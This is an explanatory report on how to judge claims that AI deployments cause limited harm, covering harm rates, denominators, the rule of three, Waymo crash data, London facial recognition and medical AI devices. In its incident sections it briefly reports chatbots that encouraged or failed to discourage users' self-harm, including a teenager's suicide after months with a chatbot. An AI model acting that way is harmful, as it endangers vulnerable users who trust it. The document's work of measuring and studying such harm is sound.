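# Evidence standards for claiming that AI deployments cause limited harm

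## What a claim of limited harm says

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to decide benefit and insurance claims, read medical scans, recognize faces in crowds, drive taxis and talk to the public. When asked whether such a system harms people, its operator usually says the harm is small or under control. Regulators, courts, customers and the people the system affects then have to decide whether to believe the operator. Harm here means damage that an AI system helped cause to a person's health, money, liberty, rights or property, or to a group or institution.

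"We have evidence of little harm" means that someone checked the system in a way that would have revealed serious harm, and found little. This differs from "we have no evidence of harm," which describes only what the speaker knows, so a company can truthfully say it about a system nobody has checked.

One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which tracks a surgeon's instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, which then sold the device, announced that it had added machine-learning software. Reuters found, in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight unconfirmed reports about the device in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 since. According to those reports, at least 10 people were injured. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the product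 in 2024, replied that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the device, its AI and the alleged injuries.

Integra has a case on the narrow point. The FDA warns that its reports often lack detail, sometimes duplicate one another and cannot alone establish blame. More operations, or a greater readiness to report, could explain part of the jump from eight to 100, and Reuters gives no figure for the number of operations. But the same gaps mean the reports can't show that the AI didn't injure patients either. FDA rules do not require makers to test most AI-enabled devices on patients, so a lack of evidence may mean only that nobody ran a study. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists four problems with raw incident counts, one of which is that people treat sparse or missing data as an absence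 of harm.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes its own crash figures. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. They had 0.01 crashes per million miles that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes over that distance, where human drivers would have had about 58. The company also publishes the data others would need to dispute these figures. The figures are evidence of little harm because a more dangerous car would have had a higher rate of these crashes.

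### The parts of a testable claim

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template for asking precise questions about AI harm. It covers the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the timeframe. They modelled it on PICO, a scheme doctors use to frame clinical questions, which also includes a comparison. A claim that outsiders can test needs all of these elements and a few more: the system and its version, the setting, the people exposed, the kind of harm, the highest rate and severity claimed, the period, the comparator and the degree of confidence.

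Few published claims have every part. London's Metropolitan Police came closer than most in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), with its figures on cameras that check passers-by against a list of wanted people.

| Part | Waymo | Metropolitan Police |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and version | Driverless taxis; one rate for all software releases | Live facial recognition; no version |
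| Setting | Surface streets in five US urban areas | Police deployments in London |
| Exposure | 271.3 million miles | More than three million faces |
| Kind of harm | Crashes with serious injury or death, among others | False alerts and what officers did next |
| Rate | 0.01 per million miles | 0.0003% of faces |
| Severity | No ceiling | No arrests; six conversations under five minutes |
| Period | Through June 2026 | September 2024 to September 2025 |
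| Comparator | Human drivers in the same areas | None |
| Confidence | 95% intervals | None |

A claim of limited harm should describe the setting as carefully as the system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed records of AI incidents and found that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capability. Many incidents involved single-purpose systems, and harm also came from how organisations integrated or supervised a system. A good record in one setting therefore may not carry over to another. For example, Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways and covers cities with no appreciable snow, so the figures offer little guidance about driving on freeways or in snow.

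Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred, counted in units such as miles, decisions or conversations. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. The choice of unit can greatly change how large the risk seems. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts, which was a minute share of the faces scanned but about one for every hundred of the 962 arrests that the deployments led to in the same year. The share of faces describes the risk to a passer-by, while the ratio to arrests is closer to what an officer wants to know when an alert comes in.

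Choosing a denominator for the rate of harm is harder in medicine. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes three things a hospital could count: outputs the AI produces, decisions in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and patient encounters in which the AI is running. The same set of injuries gives a different rate with each denominator.

An overall rate also may not show who is harmed. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten false alerts in London concerned people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force responded that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. It has also pointed to independent tests in which the tool performed consistently across demographic groups. Of these responses, only the tests are evidence of equal treatment, because a real disparity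 could easily fail to reach statistical significance in a sample of ten.

A comparator is the baseline for judging an AI system, such as the human process it replaced. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the areas where it operates, including impaired ones. Sober drivers would be a stricter comparison, but the company says their local mileage is difficult to estimate. It also concedes that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists, because police never hear of an estimated 32% of injury crashes, while Waymo must report even minor ones. Santoro points out that researchers also need to compare assisted with unassisted care to show that an AI caused bad outcomes, because the rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision cannot establish the cause.

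Press releases omit the confidence of a claim more often than any other part. Confidence is usually stated as an upper bound, which is the highest harm rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. It matters most when the count of harms is zero or close to it.

Take a sentence that any vendor might write: "Our screening tool is safe." Suppose the tool sorts job applications. With invented figures, a testable version would run:

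> Between January and June 2026, version 4.2 of the tool rejected 31,000 applicants for warehouse jobs at our British sites. We are 95% confident that no more than 2 in every 100 of those rejections were wrong, meaning that a recruiter who read the whole application would have offered an interview. When recruiters worked without the tool in the same months of 2025, 5 in every 100 of their rejections were wrong. An applicant who was wrongly rejected lost the chance at that one vacancy, and the rejection had no effect on later applications.

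The longer version is better because it is far easier to challenge. A critic can ask who re-read the applications, whether those readers knew the tool's result, and whether disabled applicants fared worse than average. It also shows how large the remaining harm could be, since 2 in 100 of 31,000 is up to 620 people. Few outsiders could make such a claim about a real employer. As Santoro notes, employers do not have to disclose when they use AI to help screen candidates, and nobody tracks how many decisions it influences.

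### Four meanings of "limited"

An operator who calls harm "limited" or "contained" may mean that it is rare, that something stops a mistake from growing past a certain severity, that someone notices the harm quickly, or that someone corrects the decision and makes up for the loss. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

Waymo's serious crashes are rare, but they can be fatal. A low crash rate does not limit how severe a crash can be.

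Police procedure, more than the software, does put some limit on the harm from the London cameras. Officers never stopped four of the ten people whom the system wrongly matched, and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. A school near Baltimore had no such safeguard in 2025. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, describes how a weapons detector there mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police came and handcuffed the student. The paper calls the model's error ordinary and attributes the severity to the surrounding procedure, which did not require a person to confirm the alert before an armed response. The error was also easy to discover quickly, but that did not help the student, who was already in handcuffs.

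The detection probability is the chance that somebody sees an injury, connects it with the AI system and records it. Erin Ralph, who is suing Acclarent, had sinus surgery with TruDi in June 2022, and her stroke became apparent after she left the hospital. When Reuters published its investigation years later, whether the software contributed was still in dispute in court. Reuters also found at least 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors from Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them, concluded that its device had missed one event, and said that "none of these reports resulted in patient harm". That may well be true of those 16 reports, but nobody reports a missed rhythm that neither the patient nor the doctor notices.

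Repair can fail even when the rest of the response is quick. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates and shared them in messaging groups. Identifying the students responsible does not retrieve the images. By contrast, when a benefits office wrongly delays thousands of payments and then pays them all a week later, the harm is common and most of it can be repaired, though a late payment may not cover what a family lost by waiting.

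### Incidents, near misses and harms that resist counting

An incident is an event in which an AI system's use or failure led to harm. Such harm includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, according to the OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). Some other definitions also include events that nearly caused harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*), so what a collection of incidents contains depends partly on the definition it uses.

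A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through chance or because a safeguard stopped it. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, which concerns the emergency care of children, uses the World Health Organization's narrower definition, in which a near miss never reaches the patient. An event that reaches the patient without hurting them is a "no harm" incident. By that standard, the cases of the four Londoners whom officers did not stop were near misses. The other six people were harmed only if an unwanted conversation with the police counts as harm, which statistics cannot determine.

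One incident can involve many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, covering two harms. For 2025 they found 12 entries, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, because a few entries described whole groups of users.

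Harm to one person at one moment, such as a crash or a wrongful arrest, is the easiest kind to count because it has a date, a place and a victim who knows about it. When harm is spread thinly over many people, the victims often don't know about it. If a ranking system costs each of a million people a few pounds, hardly anyone has reason to complain. Sidhu and colleagues note that operators may be unable to detect these effects, which leaves detection to reports from those affected. They also note that nobody has settled how to count one model's harm when it is spread across many people. The total can still be grave, and Perset and Aranda allow for small incidents that accumulate into a serious one.

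Some harm builds up over time. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who formed a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI over several months and died by suicide. This could have happened without any single message crossing a safety threshold. The case appears in their data as a loss of life because they classify cases by outcome and count only discrete events or episodes that became public. A child who becomes dependent on a chatbot but does not die may not be recorded in any database. Mengesha and colleagues find that news-based databases in general over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones.

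Harm to rights is also difficult to measure because people disagree about what to count. The Baltimore-area student had no bodily injury, so Jiao and colleagues recorded a loss of rights and freedoms. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and says it immediately deletes the data of anyone not on its list. Someone who sees no wrong in a scan would count at most ten possible harms, while someone who considers the scan itself an intrusion would count more than three million. Among other harms, the OECD's *Name it to tame it* treats financial loss and the number of people affected as much easier to count than reputational and psychological damage. Even trained readers can classify the same reports differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two people who classified harms for Jiao and colleagues reached 0.73, which by convention supports only tentative conclusions.

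### The question each kind of evidence answers

Counts of harm over a known exposure show how often harm occurs and how reassuring a count of zero should be. Accuracy scores and benchmarks measure how often a system errs on a fixed set of test cases. An organisation normally makes an impact assessment before deployment to identify whom the system may harm and decide what to do about it. Finding out whether the system itself changed outcomes requires a controlled trial or a staged pilot. Records of incidents and near misses show how the system fails in use, and appeals and complaints show whether people get wrong decisions reversed. In an independent audit, someone the operator does not control checks the operator's account against their own findings.

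Combining these takes an argument as well as data, and someone has to be responsible for making that argument. Waymo uses crash figures to show that its cars do better than human drivers, and addresses whether they are "safe enough" in a separate document, its safety case.

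## How often harm occurs, and what a count of zero shows

Operators often report that they know of no harm. This may be strong evidence that harm is rare, or almost no evidence, depending on how many times people used the system and how likely anyone was to notice harm when it occurred. Both numbers go into the formula for the upper bound on the harm rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system has the same probability p of causing harm, independent of what happens in other uses. A single use causes no harm with probability 1 − p, so n uses all cause no harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

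The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of n uses would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

When no harm has occurred in n uses, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the rate of harm. The bound is about 3 in 100 after 100 uses without harm, and about 3 in 10,000 after 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But if it were higher than the bound, there would be less than a one in 20 chance of seeing no harm in that many uses.

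Through June 2026, Waymo recorded no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of its five areas, and it lists each as a 100% reduction from the human rate. The rule of three shows how much the strength of this evidence differs among the three areas. Rates in the table are per million miles, and the last column is the chance that average human drivers would also have had no such crash over the same distance.

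| Area | Miles driven | Upper bound | Human rate | Chance of zero at the human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 | Under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars do better than people there. The Atlanta record is weak evidence, because ordinary drivers would have matched it about one time in seven. Austin is borderline. Waymo publishes two-sided intervals with a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which changes the 3 in the formula to 3.7 and raises Austin's upper bound to about 0.175, level with the human rate.

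### Harm that nobody records

The rule of three assumes that someone records every harm. If the detection probability is d, a use leads to a recorded harm with probability p × d. Putting p × d in place of p in the derivation gives

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

Suppose an agency has used an AI system for a million benefit decisions and received no reports of harm. If people report one harm in 100, the upper bound on the harm rate is 3/(1,000,000 × 0.01), or 3 in 10,000. Across a million decisions, that bound corresponds to about 300 people harmed, compared with three if every harm were detected.

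A detection probability of 1 in 100 is plausible because several things have to happen before a harm reaches the agency's records. Suppose half of the people wrongly refused a benefit realise that the decision was wrong, a fifth of those suspect the software, and a tenth of those complain in a way the agency logs. The detection probability is then 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/10, or 1 in 100.

Up to about 3/d people could have been harmed, whatever the value of n. If the agency made ten million decisions without a report of harm, its upper bound on the rate of harm would fall to 3 in 100,000, but up to 300 people could still have been harmed.

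The formula also shows that a million decisions with 1% detection give the same bound as 10,000 decisions in which somebody would have caught every harm. So the agency could improve its evidence by having competent staff review 10,000 randomly chosen decisions. The review would also help to measure d. If the reviewers found 20 harms and only one of the people harmed had complained, complaints would be catching about 5% of harms.

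Filed reports can also omit information in their written accounts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the crash reports that driverless-car companies send to the US government, which contain fixed fields and a written account of the crash. Where a field named a police agency, at least 46% of the written accounts didn't mention the police. Where a field recorded an airbag deployment, at least 18% left it out. Anyone who relied on the written accounts alone would have underestimated how serious the crashes were.

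### Other things that weaken the bound

Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so its uses are rarely independent. A system that mishandles one unusual kind of household will mishandle it every time. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of uses, n, by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of uses in each group and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If a million decisions come from 1,000 offices with 1,000 decisions each, and r is 0.05, they provide only as much evidence as about 20,000 independent decisions. Even with perfect detection, the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from 3 in a million to 1.5 in 10,000. In the extreme case, a million decisions provide no evidence about a fault that appears only under a condition that has not yet arisen, such as an error that occurs only on 29 February.

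The count n should include only uses that resemble the ones to come. When a vendor replaces the model, or a hospital starts using a tool designed for adults on children, the operator needs a reason to keep counting the earlier uses. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each release, and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the service's history, but it gives weaker support to a claim about a new release.

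Some harm takes time to appear. If a missed tumour can take two years to be discovered, a scan from last month can't yet be counted as harmless. If a tool has read a million scans but only 200,000 are more than two years old, n is 200,000, and the upper bound on the harm rate is five times higher than if all million scans counted.

Often nobody knows d. In the million-decision example, zero reports would be consistent with six people harmed if d were one half, and with 3,000 if d were 1 in 1,000. A cautious operator would use the lowest value of d that its evidence doesn't rule out. If that value is close to zero, the absence of reports puts no useful limit on the harm.

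### Adding what is already known

Trials or similar products usually give some idea of a system's harm rate before it goes into use, and Bayesian statistics combines this prior estimate with the new data. One convenient method treats the prior as a record of *a* harms in *b* earlier uses. After *n* new uses with no recorded harm, the updated estimate of the harm rate is *a*/(*b* + *n* × *d*). When *a* is 1, the 95% upper bound is about 3/(*b* + *n* × *d*), so the prior works like *b* extra uses without harm. As *b* shrinks towards zero, this bound approaches the rule of three.

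In the benefits example, n × d is 10,000. Three people with different (invented) priors would read the same silence as follows.

| Who is judging | Prior estimate | Updated estimate | 95% upper bound, per million decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An official with little to go on | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 | About 270 people |
| A critic who saw an earlier version fail | 5 in 1,000 | 5 in 11,000 | About 830 people |
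| The vendor | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 30 people |

A Bayesian bound has a more natural meaning than an ordinary one because, given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies below it. But the prior needs to be justified. Nine tenths of the vendor's evidence comes from its prior, so a regulator should ask where the 90,000 came from. If it came from tests on easy cases, the vendor's bound of 30 people is poorly supported.

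Developers of driverless cars rely on a similar kind of updating when they start with a few vehicles and use their record to justify adding more. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and consider it inevitable. They propose using conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk as the fleet grows. The assessor specifies only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its target, and then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

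### Why rare, severe harm needs vast exposure

Under the rule of three, an operator needs about 3/p uses without harm to show that the harm rate is below p. Showing that a harm affects fewer than one patient in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 patients with no observed harm if hospitals detect every case, or 30 million if they detect one case in 100.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra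 and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into public use.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million, but they do not settle the question of deaths. The 275 million miles are enough only if there are no deaths, and a single death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also covers rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor comparison for taxis on city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. Against its human benchmark, a company needs only about 14 million miles without a crash causing death or serious injury to show that it has fewer such crashes. Drawing a conclusion about deaths from that result requires assuming that whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths.

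### What driverless cars have shown

For its human benchmark, Waymo uses state records of police-reported crashes and of miles driven. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses, in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a taxi fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure would therefore make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

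Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. The table shows the main types of injury crash, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
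| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of the remaining injury crashes. In most crashes of this kind, the driverless car is probably in front. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes of all driverless operators from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle. For human drivers, the ratio was one to one. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could cause this pattern, but Jang found no sign of this. Driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, and human-driven cars in 65% of theirs.

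Waymo's method for calculating 95% intervals treats crashes as random events with a steady average rate. Applied to the roughly three serious crashes in its record, it gives a range of about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap. The interval doesn't cover errors in the human benchmark. Waymo scales up the human injury figures to account for crashes not reported to police, and says it is hard to put an interval on that correction. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

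Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and, like the newest data, showed the largest reduction at intersections. Insurance claims offer a partial check, because the other party files the claim and has money at stake. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for the overall driving population. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

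The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and events that were not crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes were judged reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

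With 64 crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. Judging which crashes people would report adds uncertainty. Jang wrote a similar rule, had an AI model apply it, and counted 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. Increasing Waymo's count by the same proportion would lower the reduction from 68% to about 60%. Results also varied by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. The evidence still supports an overall reduction, but its size is less certain than a single percentage suggests.

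IIHS could do this work because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has, since 2021, required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. At first, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. A 2025 amendment brought the threshold for property damage closer to the one for human drivers, so raw counts from before and after the change are not comparable.

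The order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that the other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Even the crash reports need careful interpretation. Jang found that Waymo lists the operator type as "None" when a car has no driver, while Cruise, a former rival, listed a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "None" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. Companies also write the accounts of their own crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the AI model Jang used to read the companies' accounts identified it as such in only seven.

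### Objections to the driverless-car figures

For serious crashes, Waymo's margin over the average human driver is wide enough to hold against a much stricter benchmark. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that this average, which includes impaired drivers, is too easy to beat. But the human rate would have to fall by about 85% to reach the top of Waymo's interval, so excluding impaired and inattentive drivers would be enough only if they accounted for nearly all the serious crashes. Compared with newer cars, which have better safety features, the reductions in insurance claims were still 86% and 90%.

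Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but included only about one million driverless miles from Waymo. Human drivers in the city would average less than half a serious crash over that distance. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing its service with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

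Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark addresses much of this objection because it comes from the same areas and types of road. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Driverless cars also often travel empty, with no passenger to injure. Jang found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes and 66% of the more severe crashes with human drivers, and empty cars explained about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer to the suspicion that injuries fell only because the cars were empty. Injuries avoided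 because a car was empty still count as a reduction in harm, but they aren't evidence of better driving.

Empty trips also affect the choice of denominator. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. A rate per mile doesn't account for the extra miles, so a passenger might reasonably want to know the risk per trip. The effect is far too small to reverse the result, because at the published rates Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replaced to have as many injury crashes.

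Waymo's best evidence on deaths comes from simulation. The company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes it more plausible that the cars will prevent deaths. But the simulation covers only crashes that humans had, so it can't reveal fatal errors that only a driverless car would make.

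The most serious objection is that an average hides some failures. Streetsblog lists Waymo cars that passed school buses, parked in bike lanes and blocked emergency vehicles, none of which counts as a crash unless there is a collision. If a stalled taxi delays a fire engine, someone may die without the crash rate changing. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nobody touches its car, even if the car helped to cause them. The company excludes these crashes because police data on human drivers also exclude them, which keeps the comparison fair but omits some of the harm.

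Regulators are still pressing for changes to autonomous vehicles despite their low crash rate. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop their cars from obstructing police, fire trucks and ambulances. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is working on new requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road. IIHS notes that NHTSA set up its crash reports mainly to track defects and enforce recalls, and a defect can justify a recall long before it has caused enough crashes to change the average crash rate. If every car in a fleet runs the same software, one fault can affect all of them at once.

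### Most other uses of AI lack an agreed denominator

Outside driving, these arguments are rarely possible because the denominator, the amount of use, is usually missing. Santoro calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. If the number of reported harms doubles in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more of the failures, detection may have improved, or twice as many systems may be in use. We can't tell from the count alone which of these happened, and each calls for a different policy.

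For deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI), Santoro finds no agreed unit of exposure. One could count the files people create, the people who see them, or the situations where a fake could do damage. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. They could presumably count the decisions it shapes, so the obstacle to measuring exposure is mostly disclosure.

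In healthcare, the three denominators that Santoro proposes differ in how hard they are to measure and in what they reveal.

- **Outputs of the model.** This captures everything the system does, including predictions that no clinician ever sees. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and current record systems cannot trace which of them contributed to an injury.
- **Decisions in which a clinician responds to a recommendation.** This measures the moment at which AI affects care. Most electronic health records do not mark such decisions as a separate category, though better logging could change that.
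- **Patient encounters in which an AI system is active.** Hospitals can estimate this most easily from existing data. But it gives an encounter in which the AI did something trivial the same weight as one in which it drove the diagnosis.

Suppose that in one year a hospital's AI systems produce 3 million outputs, clinicians make 60,000 decisions in response to AI recommendations, AI is active in 10,000 encounters, and 12 patients come to harm. The harm rate is 4 per million outputs, 2 per 10,000 decisions, or 12 per 10,000 encounters. A vendor would probably prefer to quote the rate per output because it looks the lowest.

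Santoro also wants hospitals to break the denominator down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. Each group then has fewer decisions, so the rule of three gives it a looser bound. If 30,000 decisions without a recorded harm include 600 about patients from one minority, the upper bound on the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 overall but 1 in 200 for that group, even if every harm is detected.

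Santoro argues that driverless cars are the one field that largely avoids the denominator problem, because reporting rules and vehicle data make both crashes and miles observable. This is too generous. Even in this best-measured field, IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, and the denominator depends on what that company chooses to publish.

A denominator that researchers assemble themselves may not match the harms they are counting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided driverless-car incidents from a public database by 23.4 million miles driven in California and got a rate of 1.67 per million miles. But the incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses and software glitches, so the paper urges caution about comparing this rate with human crash rates. The number of incidents rose slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, though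 neither change was statistically significant.

Even when nobody can measure the rate of harm, it may be possible to tell whether it is rising or falling. Mengesha and colleagues estimate how much harm and exposure have each changed between two periods. The number of recorded harms is roughly exposure × harm rate × detection probability. If the detection probability stays the same, it cancels out when one period's count is divided by the other's, so even a badly incomplete record can reveal a trend. A burst of press coverage would break that assumption, because people would report a larger share of the harm. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate where experts cannot narrow harm or exposure to within a factor of 100.

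## Accuracy scores and benchmarks

Operators that can't count uses and harms often cite test scores instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. The cases might be exam questions, X-rays or photographs of faces, and the score is usually the share the system gets right. Tests cost little to run, and a developer can run them before release. Vendors often quote a single accuracy figure, which describes only errors on the test even when it is correct. Some vendors have faced legal action over figures they couldn't support.

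### From a score to a harm rate

Take an invented chatbot that tells people how urgently they need medical care. To get from its score to a harm rate, we would need to know:

- how often each kind of case comes up in real use
- whether people give the chatbot the details it needs, and whether they follow its advice
- whether anything in the surrounding process, such as a call from a nurse, catches its mistakes
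- how much damage each kind of error does
- who suffers that damage.

Suppose 100,000 people use the chatbot and 1,000 of them have an emergency. It wrongly tells 8% of those 1,000 to wait, and wrongly sends 5% of the other 99,000 to hospital, so it is about 95% accurate. Suppose also that half of the 80 people wrongly told to wait do so, and no nurse steps in. If a quarter of those who wait come to serious harm, that is 10 serious injuries. The 4,950 unnecessary hospital trips also take up those patients' time and money and make everyone else at the hospital wait longer.

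Now suppose the developer makes the chatbot more reluctant to send people to hospital. It sends only 2% of the 99,000 people who don't need to go, but tells 16% of the people with emergencies to wait. Its accuracy rises to about 98%, but the number of serious injuries doubles to 20.

Some newer benchmarks try to account for the harm that errors can cause. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes one for which 29 physicians rated the benefit and harm of each action an answer might recommend. It also includes a "do nothing" comparison, because failing to recommend a necessary step can hurt a patient as much as recommending a dangerous one. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that AI systems gave advice with the potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of the benchmark's cases, and that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A test that only checked whether each statement in an answer was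 true would have missed most of these errors. The benchmark measures only potential harm, because it scores recommendations and doesn't follow patients.

### Rare cases and false alerts

The mix of cases matters most when a system is used to detect something rare. Suppose a face-matching camera scans 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted by the police.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
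| Wanted | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not wanted | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |

The camera classified 99,899 people correctly, so it was 99.9% accurate. But only nine of its 109 alerts were correct, which means about 92% were wrong. A camera that never flagged anyone would have been more accurate, at 99.99%.

The share of alerts that are correct depends on three numbers: the share of wanted people the camera flags (s), the share of other people it flags (f), and the share of the crowd who are wanted, known as the base rate (b).

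share of alerts that are correct = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here s is 0.9, f is about 0.001 and b is 0.0001. If the police pointed the same camera at a crowd in which 1,000 of the 100,000 people were wanted, it would find 900 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so about 90% of its alerts would be correct. A very low f can also make up for a low base rate. The Metropolitan Police's reported rate of false alerts is about 1/300 of this camera's, which helps to explain why the force had so few false alerts for each arrest.

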